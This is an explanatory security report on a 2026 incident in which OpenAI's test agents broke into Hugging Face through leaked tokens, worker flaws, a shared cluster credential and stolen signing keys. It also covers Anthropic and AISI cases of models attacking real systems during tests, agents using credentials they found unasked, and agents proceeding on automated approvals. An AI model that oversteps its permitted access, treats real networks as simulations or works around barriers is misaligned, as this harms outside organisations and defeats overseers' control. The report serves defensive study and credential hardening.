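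OpenAI (2026) had also mentioned credentials earlier, in a July 28 update saying that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to reach four accounts on four services. The agents had used one account as a relay and another for storage, and had only read data in the other two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The relay was probably the Modal customer's application, since OpenAI's later report describes no other account that fits. The credential may have protected only part of the application, or it may have been so easy to get that the application was open in practice. Neither company has explained the difference.

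Modal has also described the customer's mistake in two ways. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief said the customer had let anyone on the internet run code in the application. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal blamed a vulnerability in the customer's code. Both could be true if the application accepted code from anyone and the agents then exploited a flaw to get more control than intended.

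Modal says that nobody compromised its platform and that the intrusion affected no other customers, and OpenAI's report supports this. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Bloomberg that he didn't know who had set up the application. Modal never leaves such applications open by default, so the customer must have chosen to open this one. Modal advises customers to require authentication, accept connections only from known addresses and restrict outbound connections. Restricting outbound connections would have made it harder to attack other systems from the application, even for someone who had taken control of it.

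### A storage login from a paste archive

The agents also needed somewhere to keep files. On the evening of July 9, they found a user's login for a service that stores software packages and container images. The login was in a public archive of posts from the text-sharing site Pastebin. OpenAI identifies the service only as "Organization 1."

The agents uploaded their first container image 45 minutes after finding the login. They used the account until July 13 to store attack files, responses from other services and more stolen credentials, including some from Hugging Face. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, also added a label to a container image in one of the user's existing repositories. OpenAI found no effect on the service beyond this one account.

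The agents also used the account against OpenAI. They uploaded a substitute for a trusted container image and got OpenAI's internal software store to save it under the trusted image's name. Any test that later fetched the image by that name could have run the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

Because the login was in an archive, the user would have had to change it to make the archived copy useless, and deleting the original post would not have been enough. If the login had allowed only downloads, the agents could still have read what the user stored in the account but would have had to keep their own files somewhere else.

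### Fourteen write tokens in a public dataset

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site. It checked that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens where agents in later test runs could find them.

Truffle Security's scan of public datasets found 237 working Hugging Face tokens with write access, so such tokens are not rare. OpenAI doesn't name the dataset that contained the 14 tokens, so they may or may not be among the 237. Hugging Face relies on most owners to act on an emailed warning, and the owners of these 14 had either not received one or not acted on it.

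The agents could use these tokens to publish material under other people's names. The break-in began the next day, when an agent published a malicious dataset on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents used exposed user credentials together with software flaws to get further into Hugging Face, but it doesn't say whether the agent used one of the 14 tokens to publish that dataset. An agent could not have created a new dataset with a fine-grained token that covered only one existing repository.

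### The secrets one worker held

When a user uploads a dataset, programs that Hugging Face calls workers open and process it. At 04:38 on July 11, one worker processed the malicious dataset. A flaw in how it handled the file made it return some of its own local files, including its environment variables. The agents had not yet run any commands on Hugging Face's machines.

The environment variables contained working credentials. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which quotes Hugging Face's timeline, the credentials included AWS keys and a permanent password for an internal database. Within half an hour, an agent had posted credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud storage on the message board. Agents in other test runs then used these credentials without having to attack the worker again. One read ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset, and another copied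 some rows of a private dataset into a public one.

The agents found a separate flaw that let them run commands on the workers. OpenAI dates the first confirmed command to 16:07 that day. The agents later used the database password to enter the internal database. Hugging Face's logs show that they read data but changed nothing and did not copy large amounts.

Passing secrets as environment variables, as Hugging Face also does for its customers' hosted apps, keeps them out of public code, but someone who can read the running program's files can still read them. A password that expired after an hour would have been less useful to agents who shared the credentials they found and came back to them later, though agents who could read the worker's files again could also have read the new password.

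### 136 keys in one place

Hugging Face runs its workers in clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Each worker had a token for its own service account, and the machine it ran on had temporary cloud credentials. The agents read both and used them to request new 24-hour tokens for a more privileged service that managed storage.

That service needed access to storage, but Hugging Face had also given it permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster. No rule stopped a program from requesting full control of the machine it ran on. By the evening of July 11, the agents had full control of at least one machine and could read the secrets that the cluster stored for other programs, including one object that contained 136 keys.

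Hugging Face wrote that reading this object led to everything the agents did afterwards. Delinea argues that storing the keys together was the weakness, because one permission gave access to all 136. If Hugging Face had stored each key where only the program that used it could read it, the agents would have had to get into many programs to collect as many.

The agents kept collecting credentials until July 13. They took database passwords, tokens for Hugging Face's internal chat service, a key for a cloud service account and dozens of keys for outside companies. One of the chat tokens belonged to an individual user and another to an application, and the agents confirmed that both worked.

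### The shared connector credential

Hugging Face used an internal service, which it called a connector, to give people and programs access to its clusters. The connector had one credential that worked on many clusters, and Hugging Face had mistakenly put it in a group with unlimited administrator rights. The agents had read this credential along with other secrets.

At 22:43 on July 11, an agent used the credential to become an administrator of two clusters within one second. Hugging Face found signs of the same access on most of the other clusters where the credential had administrator rights. OpenAI reports narrower access, saying that the agents listed about 54 possible destinations, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and read its contents, and started a program in another cluster with full control of the machine it ran on. Hugging Face's account of how many clusters the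 agents entered is probably more reliable, since its own logs would record this directly.

OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The exact time depends on the source. Delinea's copy of Hugging Face's timeline shows an agent reading a token inside a worker at 10:10 on July 11, about six hours before the first command that OpenAI confirmed. By OpenAI's times, the agents first gained administrator access around midnight, about eight hours after their first command.

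If each cluster had had its own credential, with only the rights the connector needed there, one stolen credential would not have given access to so many clusters. Separate credentials would also have made it easier to tell which cluster the leak came from. Hugging Face shut the connector down after the intrusion and is rebuilding it.

### The signing keys

The agents also took a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and made their own tokens with it. These expired quickly, but the agents could make more.

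According to Delinea, the only observed use of the forged tokens was to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI later reported a more serious use. On July 12, an agent on the Modal customer's application used a forged token to download a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, and another agent copied it into OpenAI's test environment that evening. OpenAI's report is more convincing here because the company could trace the file to its own machines.

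Narrower permissions on existing tokens would not have helped, because whoever holds the signing key can create new tokens with any claims they choose. Hugging Face had to replace the key so that its systems would stop accepting tokens signed with the old one. Delinea recommends keeping such a key in a separate service that signs tokens on request, so that an intruder who reads a program's secrets does not find the key. Delinea sells access-management products but does not appear to be selling a signing service here, and its advice follows from how signing keys work.

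Something similar happened inside OpenAI, where agents stole the signing key of the company's internal software store on July 13 and made themselves an administrator token. They left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and the code for forging tokens in a part of the store that needed no login. On July 19, agents running a different model found these and became administrators again. The July 19 intrusion also gave agents access to 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI says these attacks on its systems did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, but they set off the alert that led to OpenAI's investigation.

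### The VPN key and the source code

Hugging Face's private network used Tailscale, a virtual private network (VPN) product that lets approved machines connect as though they were on the same local network. One of the 136 keys was a reusable key for adding machines that run automated tests. Tailscale (2026) reports that the agents copied it to outside machines and used it 181 times over several days to add machines to the network. Each added machine got the same access as a real test machine.

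Tailscale found no flaw in its product, because the key worked as designed. It says the reusable key was unnecessary. With workload identity, a test machine could have proved to Tailscale where it was running and joined the network without a stored key. With careful settings, nobody could have joined from elsewhere. Tailscale sells this feature and admits that too few customers use it. A single-use key would have let the agents add at most one machine.

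The agents had also taken a private key for the service where Hugging Face keeps its source code. Hugging Face allowed access to some of this code only from its own network, so the agents added the Modal customer's application to the VPN. Early on July 13, they downloaded four private repositories.

The credential for the code service also allowed changes. An agent modified one private repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change, and used it to make Hugging Face's automated system run a program that contacted an outside address. The proposal was then closed and its branch deleted, and no part of it reached Hugging Face's products. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, though the review may have looked only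 at what remained after the deletion. A read-only credential would have prevented the attempt, but not the copying.

### What the agents reached and what they left alone

In total, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers. They had full control of at least one machine, administrator access to several clusters, and copies of the four repositories. Hugging Face found that they had opened only five customer datasets, all of which appeared to contain challenges or solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were operational data about dataset searches.

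OpenAI later reported that the agents had taken the solutions from private datasets and files on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face found that the agents never reached the main database behind its site. OpenAI's first statement, that the solutions came from Hugging Face's production database, seems to have been wrong or loosely worded.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its customers' models, datasets or hosted apps, and found its published software packages and container images unchanged. The agents tested whether they could delete or change cloud resources, but did so in a mode where such requests have no effect. Narrow permissions would have blocked the requests anyway.

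The agents used public datasets to move stolen material. They encrypted a private 16 MB benchmark archive, split it into five parts and uploaded these to a public dataset. They also sent commands to the hijacked workers through a dataset that was public at the time, and the workers uploaded their results, including temporary cloud credentials, to the same dataset. Other people could have found this material before Hugging Face removed it. An agent in a separate test run read four of the result files, although it had not attacked any worker itself.

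### Which credentials the agents needed

The agents used many credentials, some of which gave them access that they had no other known way to get. Others only saved them time, so the number of credentials alone does not show that leaked tokens caused the intrusion.

| Step | What the agents used | Whether they had another way |
|---|---|---|
| Sending traffic through an outside machine | The Modal customer's open application | Probably, since agents had built relays with leaked tokens in May |
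| Storing files | The login from the paste archive | Yes, they also stored files in Hugging Face datasets |
| Publishing the malicious dataset | A Hugging Face account, perhaps through one of the 14 tokens | Probably, with a new account or another leaked token |
| Reading the worker's secrets | A software flaw | Yes, the flaw that let them run commands |
| Running commands on workers | A different software flaw | None known |
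| Controlling a whole machine | Over-broad permissions inside the cluster | None known |
| Entering several clusters | The shared connector credential | None known for most of them |
| Downloading the private CyberGym file | The signing key | Perhaps, since workers' credentials could read some private data |
| Copying the source code | The code service's key and the VPN key | None known |

Of the credentials used in the intrusion, the leaked user credentials were the easiest to replace. Delinea describes the agents as starting the break-in with no credential, only a dataset that Hugging Face would process. Delinea wrote this before OpenAI's technical report described the 14 tokens, but the point mostly holds, because people can publish on Hugging Face from a new account. The attacker did this in the malware attack that JFrog found in November 2026. An agent might have had trouble opening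 an account, for instance if it needed an email address, but with the leaked tokens it didn't have to try.

Cancelling these 14 tokens would probably only have delayed the agents, because they had found six others in May and hundreds more were available in public datasets. Cancelling leaked tokens across the whole site would have done more, because the agents would then have had to open accounts, and Hugging Face could have recognised these as new and linked them to each other.

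None of the user tokens gave access to Hugging Face's own systems. The agents got in only because software flaws made the workers mishandle a file that any user could have uploaded. Fixing one flaw might not have been enough, because the agents found one that returned files, another that ran commands and a third that returned pieces of a worker's memory.

The flaws alone would have given the agents access only to the workers and whatever the workers could reach. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code. noze also puts more weight on the credentials than on the flaws. The order of events supports both assessments. The agents' access to other clusters, the private network and the source code all came from credentials that worked as Hugging Face had set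 them up.

Delinea goes further and says that the intrusion came down to 12 steps, ten of which were reading credentials and two of which were making new tokens from them. Its own step-by-step list doesn't support this, because it labels only four steps as reads and includes uploading the malicious dataset and running code through a software flaw. The list does support the weaker claim that the agents never had to break a login check inside Hugging Face because they always had a valid credential.

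Better internal permissions might not have kept the agents from the solutions they were looking for. Before they controlled any machine, they had a worker's credentials, and agents used such credentials to read private data, including rows from an evaluation dataset. A service that processes private datasets must be able to read them, but the agents would have seen much less if Hugging Face had given each worker access only to the dataset it was processing. Without entering another cluster, the agents might still have got some of the solutions under the existing permissions, but they could not have copied the source code or joined the private network.

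A skilled person could have followed the same path. Delinea counts only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, in the three phases when the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. Much of the rest was preparation, searching and failed attempts. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that AI agents let an attacker test far more paths and replace failed ones much faster. Shared credentials and excessive permissions are common mistakes, and they can go unexploited for years if nobody finds a way to combine them.

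### How rotated credentials linked the two investigations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on July 13, but didn't know whose agents they were. It revoked and rotated the credentials they had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. According to Delinea, Hugging Face eventually replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt one of its main clusters from scratch.

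OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's first statement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Its staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but at first saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from the storage account that the agents had entered with the login from the paste archive. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems.

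This alone might have been a coincidence, since Hugging Face was also replacing credentials that were not known to be stolen. But during its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's internal software store. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and announced this publicly the next day.

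## What other tests and incidents show about agents and credentials

The July 2026 intrusion was unusual in its scale, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. But models had already used logins they found to break into machines in tests, and in 2026 models from two companies used found credentials on real systems that nobody had meant them to access. Most tests address either whether an agent can use a found credential or whether it will do so unasked, but not both.

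### Obtaining compute

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. They measure skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On the 11 tests covered in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

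The models did best at getting money and compute. They struggled to install a copy of a model on a new machine and to keep their access to it. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. RepliBench also scores each skill separately, so a high score doesn't show that a model could complete the whole sequence.

Identity checks can be harder to pass outside a test. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account on PyPI, the public store of Python packages, during an exercise that had internet access by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It found no free number, then tried credentials for online payment services but failed to raise the money for one. It eventually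 opened the account using another email provider, but would not have needed to register if it had had a leaked token for an existing account.

### Moving through networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to get through one machine to reach the next. On one range in 2025, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. By spring 2026, AISI had seen two models complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. The second was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

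Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) directly tested the use of stolen credentials in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a web application, take a username and password, use them to log in to the machine, and install a working copy of a language model there. The Claude and GPT models copied an open model, Qwen, because they have no access to their own weights.

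The published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting those refusals as failures lowers some of the rates substantially.

| Model | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 73% |
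| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Stealing and using the login was easier than producing a working copy. In the runs it did not refuse, the larger Qwen model gained full control of the target 64% of the time, but the second agent it started found the files to copy only 26% of the time. A smaller Qwen model gained full control in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. In a follow-up test on a different target, agents gained full control more often than they logged in (94% of runs versus 79%), because the flaw there let them run commands without a password.

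In one run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine. But the researchers had supplied the machines, each with a powerful GPU, one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The stolen logins led to full control of each machine, whereas with a more limited login the agent would have had to find another flaw to gain that control.

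*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar test on an isolated virtual network, using a model small enough to run on one GPU. Single agents often failed to break into a machine, but copies of the agent kept trying difficult targets until an attack worked, so a low success rate per attempt is little protection against many agents.

Newer models are more capable than any in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, rates Astra as able, with the right tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

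### Agents that people direct

OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of agents like those in the July intrusion. Investigators have less evidence about what criminals' agents do now, because they usually see the attacker's actions but not whether a person or an agent chose them. Brucato and Clark, for instance, could not tell how much of the November 2025 AWS intrusion a model had run. ThreatRoundup reports, however, that an AI agent built the credential-stealing malware in the fake models that JFrog found.

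In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which lets outsiders report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

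### Real systems reached during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth among runs the search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a setup mistake at Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

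| Model | Credentials it found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A password stored on another organisation's system | Became an administrator, took more credentials and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Application and infrastructure credentials at a company with the same name as the fictional target | Took the credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of data and deleted records |
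| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials on a security company's malware scanner | Entered the company's database |
| Internal research model | Credentials on an exposed debugging page | Broke into the company's application, then stopped |

SecurityWeek reported the details of the password and said the session ended only when the model ran out of computing budget. The Mythos 5 incident began with the PyPI account, which the model used to publish a malicious package. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it. One was the scanner, which installs unknown packages to check them. Such a machine is likely to run malicious code sooner or later, so it should not have held credentials that worked elsewhere.

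In these incidents, models used credentials against organisations that were not part of the task. Anthropic at first blamed this mainly on the faulty setup, since the models' written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. The models had been told to attack something, so the incidents don't show that Claude goes looking for credentials in ordinary work.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and found that Mythos 5 still attacked when the signs of a real network were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. The internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic now says the models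 were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

OpenAI's models did similar things in outside tests. In another of Irregular's exercises, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model broke into the real site, then found credentials and used them to operate it.

AISI had its own incident in late July, in a test where it deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents did so. To check whether a machine in the exercise was contacting GitHub, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. Agents can therefore leak credentials as well as find them, and a token that expired when the first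 agent's run ended would not have worked for the next one.

The rates in these reviews range from seven runs among more than 141,000 at Anthropic to one run in 12 at AISI. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations across many kinds of test. AISI counted any action outside the rules in a single hard exercise with open internet access, and most of those actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate in everyday use. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other case as serious, which suggests that such break-ins are rare even in its own research.

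### Unasked use in ordinary work

The clearest evidence from ordinary work comes from a simulation. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it continue 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so Astra's actions didn't affect real systems.

In one task, the user asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the secret token for the service's Slack bot in the running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as the service. The user had not given it permission to take the token. If the bot's job was only to post notifications, a token that could post but not read would have been enough for the service, and Astra could not have used it to read messages.

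OpenAI's monitor classed this as an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 such cases for Astra, or about one task in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most types of less serious flags were also rarer for Astra, but flags for searching for credentials were more common. Astra's count may be too low, because its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

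Anthropic has seen the same behavior in an earlier model. Its assessment mentions that Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

None of this shows models trying to spread by themselves. In December 2025, AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did try, but under particular conditions, such as being told they would be replaced. In the incidents Anthropic first reported, no model tried to copy itself elsewhere, and each kept working on its assigned task.

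### Why agents reach for credentials

Agents mostly turned to other people's credentials or systems after the permitted route failed. In May, the OpenAI agent that used a leaked Hugging Face token was looking for a file missing from its task. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it attacked the real company, and Anthropic's internal model scanned about 9,000 other systems when it couldn't reach its own. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task but found no way to do so.

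OpenAI tested how models react to barriers by giving them workplace tasks in which they had just met one, such as a message denying access. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts, and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, but an agent given too few permissions may look for another way in. Limiting the permissions on the agent's own token doesn't help much if a more powerful token is stored on the same machine.

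Training can encourage this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 flawed exercises where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It did not behave as badly before this training. Anthropic suspects that flawed exercises contributed to its real incidents, but it could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

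Newer Claude models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

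### How much instructions help

The models in these incidents usually ran without the instructions and safeguards that customers' agents have. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with OpenAI's production instructions and software than with the shorter, generic instructions it uses for testing research models.

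This is good evidence that the July agents' behaviour depended on how OpenAI ran them, and that customers' agents are much less likely to act the same way. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the instructions alone. The company didn't publish the number of runs or the rates before and after the changes. Its report identifies the software as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. The test also measured attacks on systems in general, and an agent that quietly uses a token it finds during debugging may not classify that as an attack.

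A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when many agents share what they find, because one attack could suffice, as in July. In a similar test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on a planted system in 55.4% of attempts. A hundredth of that rate is about one attempt in 180, so one attempt at each of the 198 tasks that no model had solved would still produce about one attack.

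AISI's test of Astra better shows how the wording of instructions can affect an agent's behavior. The model faced difficult simulated exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in two of 500.

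Astra had never attacked the planted system in OpenAI's own test, so a perfect score in one test doesn't carry over to another. It also often suspected that AISI's exercise was a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that suspicion affected Astra's behaviour.

Telling agents to ask for approval before acting has had mixed results. OpenAI gives its agents a policy listing when to get the user's approval. In deliberately difficult office tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Asking also works only if someone is there to answer. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it knew they were automated.

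Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. Such a statement can be false, as it was in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a model may then treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic doesn't report testing this change alone, but it found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the model saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

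Some production tools check an agent's actions instead of relying on the agent to follow instructions. In Codex, a second model can review commands that need extra permissions before they run. OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run tested. Anthropic's equivalent would have blocked two of Anthropic's first three incidents. A separate Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

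## Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Developers can limit in advance what someone can do with a leaked credential by giving it fewer permissions, giving each program its own credential, and making credentials expire. These measures work even if the owner never learns of the leak or, like many owners, never acts on it.

### Scope and sharing

A program that downloads one restricted model needs permission to read only that model. Someone who steals a fine-grained token with that permission can't read anything else, whereas a classic read token would also give them access to the owner's private repositories.

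Many leaked credentials have limited permissions. In Ayrey's scan of public datasets, most of the working Hugging Face tokens had no write access, and most of the AWS keys could not list stored data. Some owners may have chosen these limits, but strict defaults such as AWS's probably also helped. Developers who have to narrow a token's permissions themselves often don't. Only a minority of the working GitHub tokens that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware stole were fine-grained.

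When several programs share a credential, it must have every permission that any of them needs. The owner can't revoke it without stopping all of them, and can't easily tell which program leaked it. Hugging Face had this problem in July with its connector credential, which worked on many clusters.

### Five accounts and one leaked token

Suppose a member of a small team publishes a notebook that contains a Hugging Face write token. The team also runs an app on Hugging Face that uses an AWS key to save its results. A nightly training job uses the same AWS key to read a settings file that contains the team's GitHub and Modal tokens. The team's Weights & Biases key is stored on Modal.

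```
Leaked Hugging Face write token
└── Hugging Face
    └── AWS key, stored for the hosted app
        └── AWS
            ├── GitHub token, in the settings file
            │   └── GitHub
            └── Modal token, in the same file
                └── Modal
                    └── Weights & Biases key, stored on Modal
                        └── Weights & Biases
```

Someone who finds the leaked token can change the hosted app, get its AWS key and continue down the tree to all five accounts. The table shows how many accounts the thief could reach if the team had made one change beforehand.

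| Change | Accounts within reach |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The leaked token can only read one model | 1 |
| The app and the training job have separate AWS keys with the same permissions | 5 |
| They have separate AWS keys, and the app's key can only add files | 2 |
| The leaked token expires after an hour, and the thief uses it before then | 5 |
| The leaked token expires after an hour, and the thief finds it later | 0 |
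| The app uses one-hour AWS credentials instead of a permanent key | 5 |

Giving the app and the training job separate AWS keys doesn't reduce the count by itself, but it lets the team narrow the permissions on the app's key. The team couldn't do this while the two shared a key, because the training job has to read the settings file.

One-hour AWS credentials don't reduce the count either. The thief still has the Hugging Face token, and while they control the app they can get a new AWS credential whenever the old one expires. Making the leaked token expire after an hour would help more, unless the thief found it within that hour.

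Narrowing the Hugging Face token works so well here because that token is the one that leaked. If the shared AWS key had leaked instead, the thief could have reached the other four accounts no matter how narrow the Hugging Face token was. A team can't know which credential will leak, so it makes sense to narrow the ones that lead to the most accounts first.

The count also doesn't distinguish between levels of access. A thief who can only add files to the AWS account counts as having reached it, but can do much less there than an administrator.

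### How workload identity replaces a stored key

Workload identity lets a program prove its identity, so the developer doesn't have to store a key for it. Hugging Face announced this for automated publishing on June 8, 2026, in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*. CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic building and testing of code.

Suppose a team keeps its training code on GitHub and wants an automated job there to upload each new version of a model. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes how this works:

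1. The team tells Hugging Face which job to trust, by naming the GitHub repository and, if it wishes, the branch and the file that defines the job.
2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of which repository, branch and file it is running from.
3. The job sends this statement to Hugging Face and names the model repository it wants to change.
4. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the statement with the team's settings, which must match exactly.
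5. Hugging Face returns a token that can change only that repository and expires after 60 minutes.
6. The job uses the token to upload the model.

The team does the first step once, and the other steps happen on every run. The settings aren't secret. A stranger who reads them can't use them, because GitHub won't sign a statement that the stranger's job comes from the team's repository.

PyPI introduced a similar system for Python packages in 2023, which the security company Trail of Bits helped build. According to the company's *Trusted publishing* (2023), 99% of publishers never have to handle the token exchange, because PyPI's official publishing tool for GitHub does it for them.

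### Which services support it

The service that runs the job has to issue signed statements, and the service the job needs to access has to accept them. Hugging Face accepts statements from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and the build service CircleCI, and from any other provider that follows the same standard, OpenID Connect, including AWS and Google Cloud.

Several package and image stores also accept such statements. PyPI accepts them from GitHub Actions and some similar services. npm's *trusted publishers* allows up to ten trusted jobs per JavaScript package. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project on open-source security, describes the system for crates.io, the Rust package store. Docker (2026) announced support for GitHub Actions on July 31. Posit's *Trusted publishing* covers Posit Connect, which hosts data apps.

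| Service | What a job can do without a stored key | Where the job can run |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Change one repository, or download restricted models | GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, CircleCI and others |
| PyPI | Publish Python packages | GitHub and some similar services |
| npm | Publish JavaScript packages | GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI |
| crates.io | Publish Rust packages | GitHub and GitLab |
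| Docker Hub | Upload and download container images | GitHub, for organisations on certain plans |
| Posit Connect | Update an existing app | GitHub, GitLab and others |

Serverless platforms vary more in how long their credentials last. AWS's serverless functions run under roles and receive temporary credentials, so the customer doesn't have to store an AWS key for them. Modal's service users have long-lived tokens by default.

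Hugging Face's system covers jobs that need access to Hugging Face, but it doesn't help an app hosted there that needs an OpenAI key or a database password. Its permissions are also less flexible than a fine-grained token's. A job can get either a token that can change one repository or a read-only token for restricted models. The read-only token can't open the user's private repositories, so a job that only has to read a private dataset would need a token that can also change it.

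### What can still go wrong

Workload identity moves trust from a stored key to the system that runs the job. PyPI's *security model* warns that a weakness in an automated job can be equivalent to a stolen credential, because anyone who controls the job can request a token. Anyone who intercepts the job's signed identity statement can also use it to get tokens until the statement expires.

In the July intrusion, an agent got Hugging Face's automated build system to run a program from a branch of a private code repository. If another service had trusted every job from that repository, the program might have been able to get a token for that service. A rule that named the main branch as well as the repository would have blocked a job from the agent's branch. Hugging Face recommends naming the branch or the job's file in rules for its own system, but doesn't require it.

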